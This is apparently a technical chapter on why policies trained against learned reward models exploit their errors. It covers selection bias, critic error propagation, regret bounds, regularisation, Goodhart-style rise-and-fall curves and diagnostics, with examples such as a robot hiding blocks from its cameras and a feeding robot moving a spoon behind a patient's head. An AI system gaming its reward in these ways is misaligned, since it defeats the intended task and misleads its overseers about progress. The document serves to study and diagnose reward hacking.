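Choosing behaviours by their predicted return favours those the reward model overrates, even though reward models have no general tendency to overestimate. Suppose that many behaviours have the same true return, and that the model's prediction for each is the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. An algorithm that picks the highest prediction then picks the behaviour with the largest positive error. The average size of that error grows with the number of behaviours searched, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 behaviours to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

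In that set-up all the behaviours are equally good, so the choice doesn't affect the true return. If the true returns also vary, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the errors, the best-looking of 1,000 behaviours appears to beat the average by about $4.6\sigma$, and half of that lead is real. The policy does worse than predicted but still much better than average. Independent errors of this size therefore can't explain an arm that ends up with nothing.

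That outcome becomes likely when the errors are larger where labels are missing. Suppose a model exactly predicts the returns of 1,000 familiar behaviours, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also predicts the returns of 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours, which are all truly 0, with errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The highest predicted return is about 3.2 among the familiar behaviours and about 9.7 among the unfamiliar ones. The algorithm therefore picks an unfamiliar behaviour almost every time, even though the model underrates as many of them as it overrates.

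Real errors are correlated, because one network makes all the predictions and similar inputs get similar errors. For example, the straight line overrates every height above 4, so a thousand ways of holding the gripper too high are closer to one independent draw of the error than to a thousand. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best of 1,000 would be overrated by about 1.0 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.2 if the errors were independent.

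The average is misleadingly reassuring because it combines two very different cases. The policy avoids the whole region when the shared error is downward, but when the error is upward, nearly every behaviour there is overrated, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for a rare overrated one.

Shared errors often come from a feature that accompanied success in the data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which is about generative models, writes the learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. For a lifting task, the spurious feature might be a raised hand. The hand and the object rise together in the labelled data, so the labels don't determine how much weight each should get. Optimisation then favours raising the hand without the object, because an empty hand is easier to raise. In a small example in the paper, training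 on the learned reward lowers true quality, even though that reward looked predictive on the training data.

### From one overrated state to the route that leads there

The critic's estimates include future rewards, so an error in the reward model spreads backwards along the route to the overrated state.

Suppose the reward model is right everywhere except in one state, where it predicts 1 and the true reward is 0. At first, the critic's targets are too high only for steps that end in that state. Once the critic has learned from those targets, its inflated estimate, multiplied by $\gamma$, raises the targets for the steps before them, and then for the steps before those. An error of $E$ in the value of the overrated state becomes an error of $\gamma^k E$ in states $k$ steps before it. D4PG uses five-step targets, so the error spreads back five steps at a time.

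If the robot can only pass through the overrated state, $E$ is 1. If it can stay there, it collects the false reward at every step, and $E$ approaches $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. The critic's estimate is then too high by about 90 ten steps away from that state, and by about 37 a hundred steps away. The actor's gradient can therefore turn away from the task long before the robot reaches a state where the reward model is wrong.

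A per-step reward also favours delusions that are quick to reach. Suppose that lifting an object takes 100 steps, during which the policy earns nothing, and then earns 1 per step for as long as the arm holds the object. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lift is worth about 37 at the start. A delusion ten steps away with a predicted reward of only 0.5 per step is worth about 45. The policy will therefore abandon the lift for the delusion, even though the reward model gives the delusion half as much reward per step.

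Ending the episode at the first predicted success stops the policy from collecting more reward by staying there, but a shortcut still has an advantage. A false positive after 10 steps has a discounted value of 0.90 at the start of the episode, compared with 0.61 for a genuine success after 50 steps.

A policy can exploit an overrated state only if the robot's experience includes that state, or one similar enough for the critic to generalise from, so weak exploration can prevent the exploitation. Suppose the model in the gripper example instead predicts 0 between heights 5 and 9 and 2.5 only at height 10. The policy holds the object at 4, and random noise overrides it with an upward move one time in ten. Reaching height 10 takes six such moves in a row, a chance of one in a million. A physical arm that makes 20 decisions a second would need about 15 hours to get there once. A simulated run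 of ten million steps would get there roughly ten times.

So the protection depends on how long training lasts and on the shape of the error. An arm that explores too little to find the delusion may also fail to find the grasp.

### When a small error guarantees a small loss

*Regret* is how much lower a policy's true return is than that of the best available policy. How much regret can a reward model cause if its error on the data is small?

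Let $d(s)$ be the share of the data at state $s$, and let $\mu_\pi(s)$ now be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends there, so that $J$ and $J_\phi$ become average rewards per step. Write $\epsilon$ for the model's root-mean-square error on the data. If the data contain every state that $\pi$ visits, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|J_\phi(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;C_\pi\,\epsilon,\qquad C_\pi=\sqrt{\sum_s\frac{\mu_\pi(s)^2}{d(s)}}$$

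The factor $C_\pi$ is 1 when the policy visits states in the same proportions as the data, and grows as the policy concentrates on states that are rare in the data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for language models and calls its coverage coefficient an "amplification factor".

A bound on regret follows in one line. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best for the pseudo-reward. Then

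$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-J_\phi(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_\phi(\pi^*)-J_\phi(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_\phi(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\le(C_{\pi^*}+C_{\hat\pi})\,\epsilon$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $J_\phi$. A small error therefore guarantees a small regret, provided the data cover what both the best policy and the learned policy do. Good demonstrations cover what the best policy does, but nobody can check in advance whether they cover what the learned policy does, because that depends on the model's errors. The straight line has $\epsilon=0$, but its best policy goes to height 10, where there are no data, so the bound does not apply.

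The last bracket also shows why overestimates and underestimates have different effects. If a model never overestimates, that bracket can't be positive either, and the regret is at most the amount by which the model underrates the best policy, so the data need to cover only good behaviour.

Even when the data cover every state, guaranteeing a small regret can require a very small error in the learned reward. If each state makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, $C_\pi$ is at most $1/\sqrt p$, so for that dataset a small enough error guarantees a small regret. But if $p$ is one in a million, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 per step requires an error of at most 0.00005.

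The guarantee no longer holds if one fixes the error first and lets the dataset vary. Suppose the model assigns a false reward of 2.5 to a single state that makes up a millionth of the data, and is correct everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.0025. If the robot can stay in that state and the true reward there is 0, the policy can still lose almost all the true reward it could have earned. The same can happen with any error above zero if the state is rare enough in the dataset. A low test error therefore does not guarantee low regret unless one also knows how the test data were distributed over the states that the policy will visit.

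In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. A reward model that is too high by the same amount for every action in a situation still ranks those actions correctly, however large the error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret in these problems using the error that remains after subtracting its average over the actions in each situation. A robot's actions also determine its next state, so an error that depends only on the state can change which action the model favors. Such an error in the straight line is enough to send the gripper to the top.

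Regularisation, in this setting, means subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy departs from some reference behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove what this can achieve. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between pseudo-reward and true reward over the states and actions of the base policy, and let $\sigma_\phi$ and $\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards there. Let $\mu_\pi$ now count pairs of states and actions. For a policy that takes only actions that the base policy sometimes takes, in states that it sometimes visits,

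$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{J_\phi(\pi)-J_\phi(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_\phi}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}-1$ over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits, and it is 0 when both policies visit them equally often.

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them $Z_\phi$ and $Z$. The part of the pseudo-reward that the true reward doesn't account for is $W=Z_\phi-\rho Z$. Under the base policy $W$ has mean 0 and variance $1-2\rho^2+\rho^2=1-\rho^2$. Its mean under $\pi$ is therefore

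$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[W]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1\Big)W\right]\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\,\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Writing $W$ out and solving for the mean of $Z$ gives the theorem.

The theorem's condition is hard to meet even when the correlation is as high as 0.9. Suppose the new policy spends all its time in a region where the base policy spends 1% of its time, and divides its time within that region in the same proportions as the base policy. Then $\chi^2=99$, and the theorem guarantees a true improvement only if the predicted improvement exceeds 4.3 standard deviations.

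Laidlaw and colleagues turn the inequality into a training objective, $J_\phi(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda=\sigma_\phi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Any policy that scores higher on this objective than the base policy is guaranteed to have a higher true return too. Such a policy may not exist, and they also prove that improvement is hard to guarantee in general. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, notes that the penalty keeps the policy closer to the base policy when the correlation is weaker. Setting the penalty exactly requires $\rho$, which nobody can compute without access to the true reward.

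Restricting the gripper's policy to heights that the base policy visits would solve the problem completely. If those heights run from 0 to 4, the model's reward is correct at all of them, and the best permitted policy holds the object at 4.

It matters that the penalty applies to states and not just to actions. A policy that departs from the reference action in 1% of its steps is very close to the reference policy at each step, but over 400 steps it has a 98% chance of departing at least once, and one departure can be enough to drop an object. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose actions stay close to the base policy's but which tends to give slightly less insulin, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee like the one above.

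### Whether stronger optimisers exploit more

If search finds the errors in a reward, better search should find more of them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic test of this. It used nine faulty rewards, all written by hand rather than learned, in four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave one part of the goal too little weight, some replaced a quantity with a related one, and one measured traffic speed only near a junction.

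Pan and colleagues trained actors and critics on each faulty reward, varying their parameter counts by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, the fall was sudden and came with a new kind of behaviour. For example, when the faulty reward was average speed, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway and only the larger ones blocked the on-ramp, so testing only small networks would not have revealed the hack. Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced it.

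They also varied the agents' abilities in other ways. In the traffic simulator, rounding the car's acceleration less coarsely left the faulty reward about the same but lowered the true one. In the epidemic simulator, giving the policy better information through more testing slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward under a formula that put too little weight on smooth movement. That formula is not among the five failures, presumably because they were counted by varying network size, so whether a formula counts as a failure can depend on which ability is varied.

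The other results are less clear. One Riverraid reward rose when the plane survived and fell when it fired, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points, so greater ability raised both rewards. A few agents, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without moving.

The insulin case, one of the five failures, is open to dispute. Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the faulty one. Larger networks reduced the risk, but the extra insulin they used cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator but took health as the true reward and the price of insulin as the proxy. The choice of true reward determines whether the larger networks were hacking their reward or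 treating the patient well.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the hacked rewards were bad proxies by computing the correlation between the faulty and the true reward over 30 episodes, once with a policy from the first 1% of training and once with the trained policy that had the highest faulty reward. The correlation was lower for trained policies but still high in most cases, and it was negative in only one traffic task. A high correlation between a proxy and the true reward on a policy's own behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is safe to maximise further.

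Optimising a proxy reward doesn't always lower the true return, even when the best policy for the proxy can be found reliably. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used small artificial environments in which a program can compute the best policy without exploring. They drew true rewards at random, mixed each with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality, and optimised the proxies with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

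Neither study measures how often this happens with a reward model trained on camera images. A learned model can be wrong in many places that nobody has listed, so a stronger optimiser should have more errors to find than in a hand-written formula, which may have only one loophole. The nearest evidence from continuous control is the single failed Ant run in Opryshko and colleagues' experiment, which did not vary the strength of the optimiser.

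## Why true performance stops rising or falls

A policy that trains on a faulty reward model can stop improving while it is still far from success, or it can improve for a while and then get worse. Xu and Denil saw both in one experiment, where the task and learning algorithm stayed the same and only the reward model differed.

### Three tasks and two reward models

The experiment used three simulated tasks: the walker from the DeepMind Control Suite, a public benchmark, and lifting and stacking with the Jaco arm. The annotated data consisted of 50 trajectories (50,000 labelled states) for the walker, 50 (20,000 states) for lifting and 200 (80,000 states) for stacking, the hardest of the three.

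The plain reward model was a small convolutional network, the standard type for images. Xu and Denil randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured its training images because this improved the model's performance. They then froze the model and used D4PG to train a policy on the model's predictions. The policy received no images.

The other reward model was an ensemble of such networks, each with different random starting weights. The policy received the lowest of their predictions as its reward, so the reward was too high only if every network overestimated it.

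Xu and Denil plotted mean return against environment steps, with five trials per curve and a 95% confidence interval. On the walker, the return levelled off soon after training began with the plain model. It rose higher at first with the ensemble, but the policy soon deteriorated. They attribute both results to reward delusions, and say the ensemble's decline occurred because none of its networks could make reliable predictions. Versions that added a discriminator to the plain model did well on the same task.

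In lifting, policies trained with the plain model and with the ensemble performed similarly, and both did worse than policies trained on the true reward. For stacking, Xu and Denil's text discusses only the methods with discriminators, except to describe a policy trained with the plain model that hides the blocks from the cameras.

### How a plateau and a decline arise

Write $E(\pi)=J_\phi(\pi)-J(\pi)$ for the total error that a policy collects. Between two moments in training, the changes in these quantities satisfy

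$$\Delta J=\Delta J_\phi-\Delta E$$

The learner increases $J_\phi$. If $E$ stays constant, the true return rises by the same amount. If $E$ grows as fast as $J_\phi$, the true return stays flat, and if $E$ grows faster, the true return falls.

The true return also stops changing when the pseudo-return cannot rise further because delusive behaviour already scores as well as real progress. For example, capping the output of the gripper's straight-line model at 1 gives every height above 4 the same score as success. In such a region, the critic learns the same value for every action, so its gradient is zero and gives the actor no direction in which to improve.

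The walker's true return probably plateaus because, once standing still in mid-stride earns about as much pseudo-reward as walking, learning to move forward brings no further gain and risks a fall. The upright body still earns some true reward, so the true return levels off above zero. Xu and Denil's frames of the posing walker fit this account, but their learning curves include only the true return, so they don't show whether the pseudo-return had also stopped rising.

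The critic can also impose a cap. In these runs it could only represent returns between 0 and 100. If the reward never exceeds 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100. A regression network can predict rewards above 1, but the critic clips any return above 100 to 100. Two behaviours that both reach this limit then get the same value when the actor is trained, even if the reward model ranks one above the other.

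True performance falls only if the policy gives up true reward it was already earning. Suppose holding an object earns 0.8 per step in both true reward and pseudo-reward, while moving the hand out of view earns 0.9 in pseudo-reward but 0.1 in true reward.

| Steps spent holding | Steps spent out of view | Pseudo-return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| 300 | 100 | 330 | 250 |
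| 0 | 400 | 360 | 40 |

The pseudo-return rises by 40 points while the true return falls by 280. Someone who saw only the pseudo-return would see a modest late improvement.

The same reward model produces a plateau if the policy learns the two behaviours in the opposite order. A policy that learns to hide its hand before it learns to lift gets a true return of 40. Switching to a proper lift would lower its pseudo-return, so it keeps hiding its hand and its true return stays at 40. The shape of the true-return curve depends on when the policy finds the delusion as well as on the size of the reward model's error.

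This may also explain why the ensemble did better and then worse on the walker. A behaviour that every network wrongly rewards is presumably harder to find than one that a single network wrongly rewards, so the policy can learn some real walking before it finds such a behaviour and stops walking well. Xu and Denil did not test this explanation.

### Why the true return can turn down past a point

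Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. They again represent each policy as a point $\mu_\pi$ and each reward as a direction. The coordinates of $\mu_\pi$ are the policy's discounted visit counts, this time for each pair of state and action. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat walls. The walls exist because visit counts can't be negative. A policy that reaches a wall has stopped taking some action in some state.

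Suppose that training always moves in the direction that raises the pseudo-return fastest. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the true reward and the pseudo-reward, after removing the parts that affect all policies equally. Inside the solid, the path runs parallel to the pseudo-reward, so the true return rises whenever $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. At a wall, the path has to turn and follow the wall. The pseudo-return still rises in this new direction, but the true return may fall.

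A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Both rewards have length 1, and $\theta$ is 40 degrees. The path first meets a wall whose perpendicular is 60 degrees to the left of the pseudo-reward, then one whose perpendicular is 20 degrees to the left of it. The table gives the change in return per unit of distance along the path.

| Part of the path | Pseudo-return | True return, if the true reward tilts left | True return, if it tilts right |
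|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Along the first wall | +0.87 | +0.34 | +0.98 |
| Along the second wall | +0.34 | −0.34 | +0.87 |

The true return falls along a wall only if $\theta$ is larger than the angle between the pseudo-reward and that wall's perpendicular. In the left-tilting case, $\theta$ is 40 degrees, which is less than the 60-degree angle at the first wall but more than the 20-degree angle at the second, so the true return peaks at the corner between them. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle to the perpendicular shrinks as steepest ascent continues, so the true return becomes more likely to fall the longer the ascent runs. In the right-tilting case, the path is the same but the true return never falls.

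They derive a stopping rule from this. If the angle is known to be at most $\theta$, optimization should stop when the pseudo-return gained per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the pseudo-reward. Beyond that point, the return under at least one reward within the permitted angle would fall. In the example, $\sin 40°$ is 0.64, so the rule stops the path at the corner. That is the best possible point if the true reward tilts left. If it tilts right, stopping there forgoes a gain of 0.87 per unit of remaining distance. The rule stops at the same point in both cases because it uses only the pseudo-reward and the bound on the angle.

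Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory and the rule in small artificial environments: grids up to 14 cells on a side, some with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size. The proxies ranged from almost perfect to unrelated, so this figure does not estimate how often a robot's reward model will fail. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks. The number of states made no significant difference.

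The stopping rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward from using it ranged from 10% in the random environments to 44% in the grids with a cliff. The effect varied widely between cases. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, and in a few grids stopping early saved more than 60%.

The rule is difficult to use on a robot for two reasons. It needs the visit counts of each policy, which are hard to estimate when there are many states. It also needs a bound on the angle $\theta$, which depends on errors in all states, including those far outside the covered region. A designer who suspects a severe delusion can only assume a large angle. As $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees, $\sin\theta$ approaches 1 and the rule ends training almost at once.

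Karwowski and colleagues' curves also differ from learning curves. Each point is a policy fully optimised under a penalty of a certain strength, and the penalty weakens along the curve. Applying their account to a training run assumes that the run follows something like steepest ascent. They expect this of most policy optimisation methods, but they did not test it with neural networks.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported the same rise and fall for language models in 2022, and found that the fall was gentler with larger reward models and larger training sets.

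### Searching harder against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, varied the strength of optimisation against learned rewards in continuous control. They used a planner, which searches for good actions at every step instead of training a policy in advance. The planner starts from a policy that imitates the labelled data, samples 256 variations of that policy's next 20 actions, and sums the predicted rewards of each plan $A$ to get its predicted return $G_\phi(A)$. It then averages the plans, weighting each in proportion to $e^{\beta G_\phi(A)}$, executes the first action of the averaged plan, and searches again. A higher $\beta$ strengthens the optimisation by concentrating the weight on the plans with the highest predicted returns.

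The reward model had learned from people's choices of one recorded segment from each pair. The planner tested its plans in the true simulator, so errors in a learned physics model could not cause a failure.

On HalfCheetah, the imitating policy earned a true return of 412. Gentle search against the learned reward raised this to 480, but hard search lowered it to 262, below the original 412. When the search used the true reward instead, gentle search reached 884 and hard search reached 980.

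On a task where an arm opens a drawer, even gentle search lowered the true return. The imitating policy earned 898, close to the best possible. With a reward model trained on 500 artificially labelled pairs, the true return fell to 707 under gentle search and 504 under hard search. When there is almost no true return left to gain, most of a planner's gain in pseudo-return must be error.

With 2,000 labels, harder search raised the true return on the drawer task from 899 to 948. On a task where the arm slides a plate, it still lowered the true return, from 977 to 319. Accurate labels did not prevent this kind of failure. One author judged 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing their scores, and, excluding ties, 97.6% of the judgements agreed with the true ranking. Hard search against the reward learned from these judgements still left the drawer shut in all 20 runs.

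Bakshi and Bose give an exact condition for the turning point. Let $G(A)$ be the true return of plan $A$. If one draws a plan at random according to the planner's weights, its expected true return changes with the strength of the search as

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[G(A)\big]=\operatorname{Cov}_\beta\big(G(A),\,G_\phi(A)\big)$$

The true return rises while predicted and true returns are positively correlated among the plans that the planner currently favours, and falls once that correlation becomes negative. As $\beta$ grows, the planner favours fewer and more extreme plans. A reward model that ranks ordinary plans correctly can still misrank these. Its accuracy on held-out labels, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 in these experiments, doesn't measure how well it ranks the extreme plans.

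These results show that the true return can rise and then fall on a standard simulated body when the only thing that changes is how hard the algorithm optimises a learned reward. They don't show how often D4PG would produce the same curves, because they come from a planner rather than a trained policy, and the planner has no critic and looks only 20 steps ahead.

### Telling a reward delusion from other causes

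Bakshi and Bose's results on Hopper, a one-legged simulated body, show that true return can fall for reasons other than exploitation of the learned reward. Harder search lowered the true return from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, but with the true reward it fell even further, from 575 to 396. Hard search makes the hopper fall over, and the planner looks only 20 steps ahead, too few to predict the fall. As the search got harder, the gap in true return between the two rewards shrank from 107 to 40 points on Hopper but grew from 404 to 718 on HalfCheetah.

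*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) also used a control run to rule out a plausible diagnosis. The paper studies algorithms that use a learned model of the physics to look several steps ahead when they compute the critic's targets. Longer horizons stopped helping, and the benefit shrank in the same way when the algorithms used the true physics. The cause therefore could not be errors that accumulate in the learned model, as earlier researchers had believed.

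True performance can stay flat or fall under a learned reward for several reasons other than a delusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats reward hacking, unstable optimisation and failed exploration as separate faults in its chapter on diagnosis. The robot may never find a successful grasp, or the critic may diverge. The reward model may also make the opposite error to a delusion and predict almost no reward for anything, including success.

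A reward model can also be accurate, in the sense that it ranks behaviour correctly, and still lead to slow learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments on language models in which a perfectly accurate reward model produced slower progress than less accurate ones, because its rewards barely varied across the policy's outputs. When two outputs get nearly equal rewards, training only weakly favours the better one.

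To tell these causes apart, the experimenter can train the same learner on the true reward, compare the pseudo-return with the true return, and check whether the prediction error in the visited states is positive or negative. The table gives the typical pattern for each cause.

| Cause of the flat curve | Same learner on the true reward | Pseudo-return | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward delusion | Succeeds | High or rising | Strongly positive |
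| Reward near zero everywhere | Succeeds | Low | Negative where the robot makes progress |
| Correct ranking with tiny differences | Learns faster | Rises slowly | Either sign |
| Poor exploration | Usually fails too | Low | Small |
| Unstable critic | Usually fails too | Erratic or falling | No consistent sign |

If the control run on the true reward succeeds, the learner is capable of the task and the learned reward is probably at fault, but the run doesn't show whether that reward is too high, too low or too flat. It can also hide an exploration problem if the true reward guides the search by rising smoothly as the hand approaches the object and the learned reward misses those early steps.

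An unstable critic calls for a more specific check. The difference between the critic's estimate at the start of an episode and the policy's true return splits into two parts:

$$Q(s_0,a_0)-J(\pi)=\big[Q(s_0,a_0)-J_\phi(\pi)\big]+\big[J_\phi(\pi)-J(\pi)\big]$$

Both returns start from the state $s_0$ and the policy's own action $a_0$. The first bracket is the critic's error, which one can measure on a physical robot by adding up the discounted pseudo-reward the robot collects. The second is the reward model's error, and measuring it requires the true reward or a person's judgement of the episode. In a reward delusion, the second bracket is large even if the first is near zero.

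Smooth training is no evidence that the reward is right. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), an agent learned first from the true reward and then from a version with a fixed bias. The agent's true return declined while its policy kept updating and nothing diverged numerically.

A rising success rate can also be misleading, because some failures may become more common at the same time. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a robot policy on Robometer, a reward model that scores images, increased both task success and wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the instructed action on the wrong object. Training the same policy on the simulator's own signal for a completed task increased only success. A plot of success rate alone would not show this difference, so failures should be counted separately.

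Xu and Denil's data pass most of these tests. They trained the experts for all three tasks with D4PG on the true reward, so the learner could explore well enough to solve the tasks when the reward was right. On the walker, the versions with a discriminator used the same learner and did well, which is further evidence against a fault in the learner.

In lifting, the plain model's prediction error was strongly positive, which suggests a delusion. A version with one kind of discriminator earned about the same true reward, but its error was strongly negative. The two policies failed for opposite reasons, which would not have been clear from their true returns alone. For the walker, there are only recorded frames and no measurement of prediction error, so the evidence that a delusion caused its plateau is good but less complete.

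### What five trials on three tasks can show

Five runs per reward model are enough to detect a large and consistent difference. If two reward models were equally good, the chance that all five runs with either one would beat all five runs with the other is 1 in 126.

Five runs give little information about occasional failures. In Opryshko and colleagues' Ant experiment, errors in a frozen reward model ruined one run in ten. At that rate, a set of five runs has a 59% chance of including no ruined run. Even if all five runs are good, the result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

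The mean of five runs can also have a shape that no single run has. Suppose each run climbs to a return of 300 and then abruptly collapses to 0, each at a different time. The mean falls in five steps of 60 points, which looks like a gradual decline. Similarly, a plateau at 120 could be the average of two runs at 300 and three at 0. Wide confidence intervals suggest such a mixture, but the individual curves are needed to confirm it.

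The annotated trajectories for each task came from one expert's checkpoints, so the five trials don't show how the result would change with another expert's data. If the trials also shared one trained reward model, they measure only how much policy learning varies given that model's errors.

Two of the three tasks, lifting and stacking, share an arm, a tray, a set of objects and two cameras, so the experiment covers less variety than three separate tasks would. It shows that a reward model trained on tens of thousands of exact labels can stop a policy from improving or make it worse. Estimating how often this happens on other tasks, with other networks or with human labels would require many more tasks.

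## Errors on behaviour that resembles the demonstrations

A reward model can be just as wrong about behaviour that looks normal as about behaviour that produces images no demonstrator would have recorded, such as an arm hiding the blocks from its cameras. Many things accompany success in the training data, such as the hand moving forwards, the joints speeding up or a drawer sliding open. If the model has learned to reward one of these, a policy can earn reward by producing it without doing the task.

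### A spoon behind the patient's head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this mistake in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. A later paper, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), calls the mistake reward confusion.

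These reward models learned from preferences between trajectories, so no single step carried a reward label. A program mixed random actions into an expert policy to get trajectories of varying quality, then used the true reward to mark the better one in each pair. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the sums of predicted rewards over two trajectories, training adjusts the network so that

$$P(B\text{ preferred to }A)=\frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

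matches the labels. The largest dataset contained 52,326 pairs, which is the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form. Tien and colleagues tested each model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
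|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policy learner did not cause the failure, since in all three tasks the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the policy trained on the true one. In Feeding, for example, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of 277 and a true return of −27, compared with 124 and 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

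The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. In most of the recorded trajectories, the spoon approached from the front. While the spoon is in front of the mouth, its distance from the mouth and its signed position relative to the mouth decrease together, so a model that rewards a low signed position ranks nearly all the recorded pairs correctly. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows again, but the signed position keeps falling, so the predicted reward keeps rising.

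In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But high joint speed was correlated with slightly higher reward in the data, and the policy could raise the speed far beyond any in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that have no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds, the Reacher policies improved drastically. This didn't help in Feeding, where the model's error involved the position of the spoon, an input it needs.

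Removing a necessary input from the reward model also lowers success. In a separate comparison on Feeding, policies succeeded in 97.3% of episodes when the reward model could observe the food and in 4.0% when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

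High accuracy on held-out pairs did not ensure that a reward model would lead to good behaviour. In the experiments with noisy preferences, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

These errors only partly concern familiar behaviour. The correlation comes from ordinary trajectories, but the policy exploits it by moving into states with little data, such as extreme speeds or the far side of the head. Tien and colleagues measured this shift and found that it was larger when the model had irrelevant inputs.

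### Reward models that read an instruction

Each of those models covered one task. In 2026, two groups released reward models meant to work for many robots and many tasks. Both started from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together that can answer questions about a video and a written instruction.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) took most of its videos from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Because those demonstrations are successes, the researchers had to create failed examples. They changed a video's instruction, so that a recording of a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. With human-graded robot trials from a second source, the training set contained 45,072 examples. The model scores each episode at its end, from 1 (no success)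 to 5 (perfect completion).

On 2,831 test episodes with human-checked scores, the 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error among 22 models. The 4-billion-parameter version was off by 0.845 points, or 1.450 when trained without the manufactured failures. Using the larger version as the reward on a physical arm raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Rewards from a human judge led to 75% and 90% success on the same tasks.

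In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained with that model. They concluded that this accuracy is an effective signal of how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the same name on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The model predicts progress and the probability of success at every frame, as well as which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. Failed attempts need no progress labels, because the model can learn from them by comparing them with successes. To tie the score to the instruction, training also pairs videos with the instructions of other tasks and sets the target progress for these pairs to 0.

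On 976 new trajectories, the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two versions of RoboReward reached 0.50 and 0.47.

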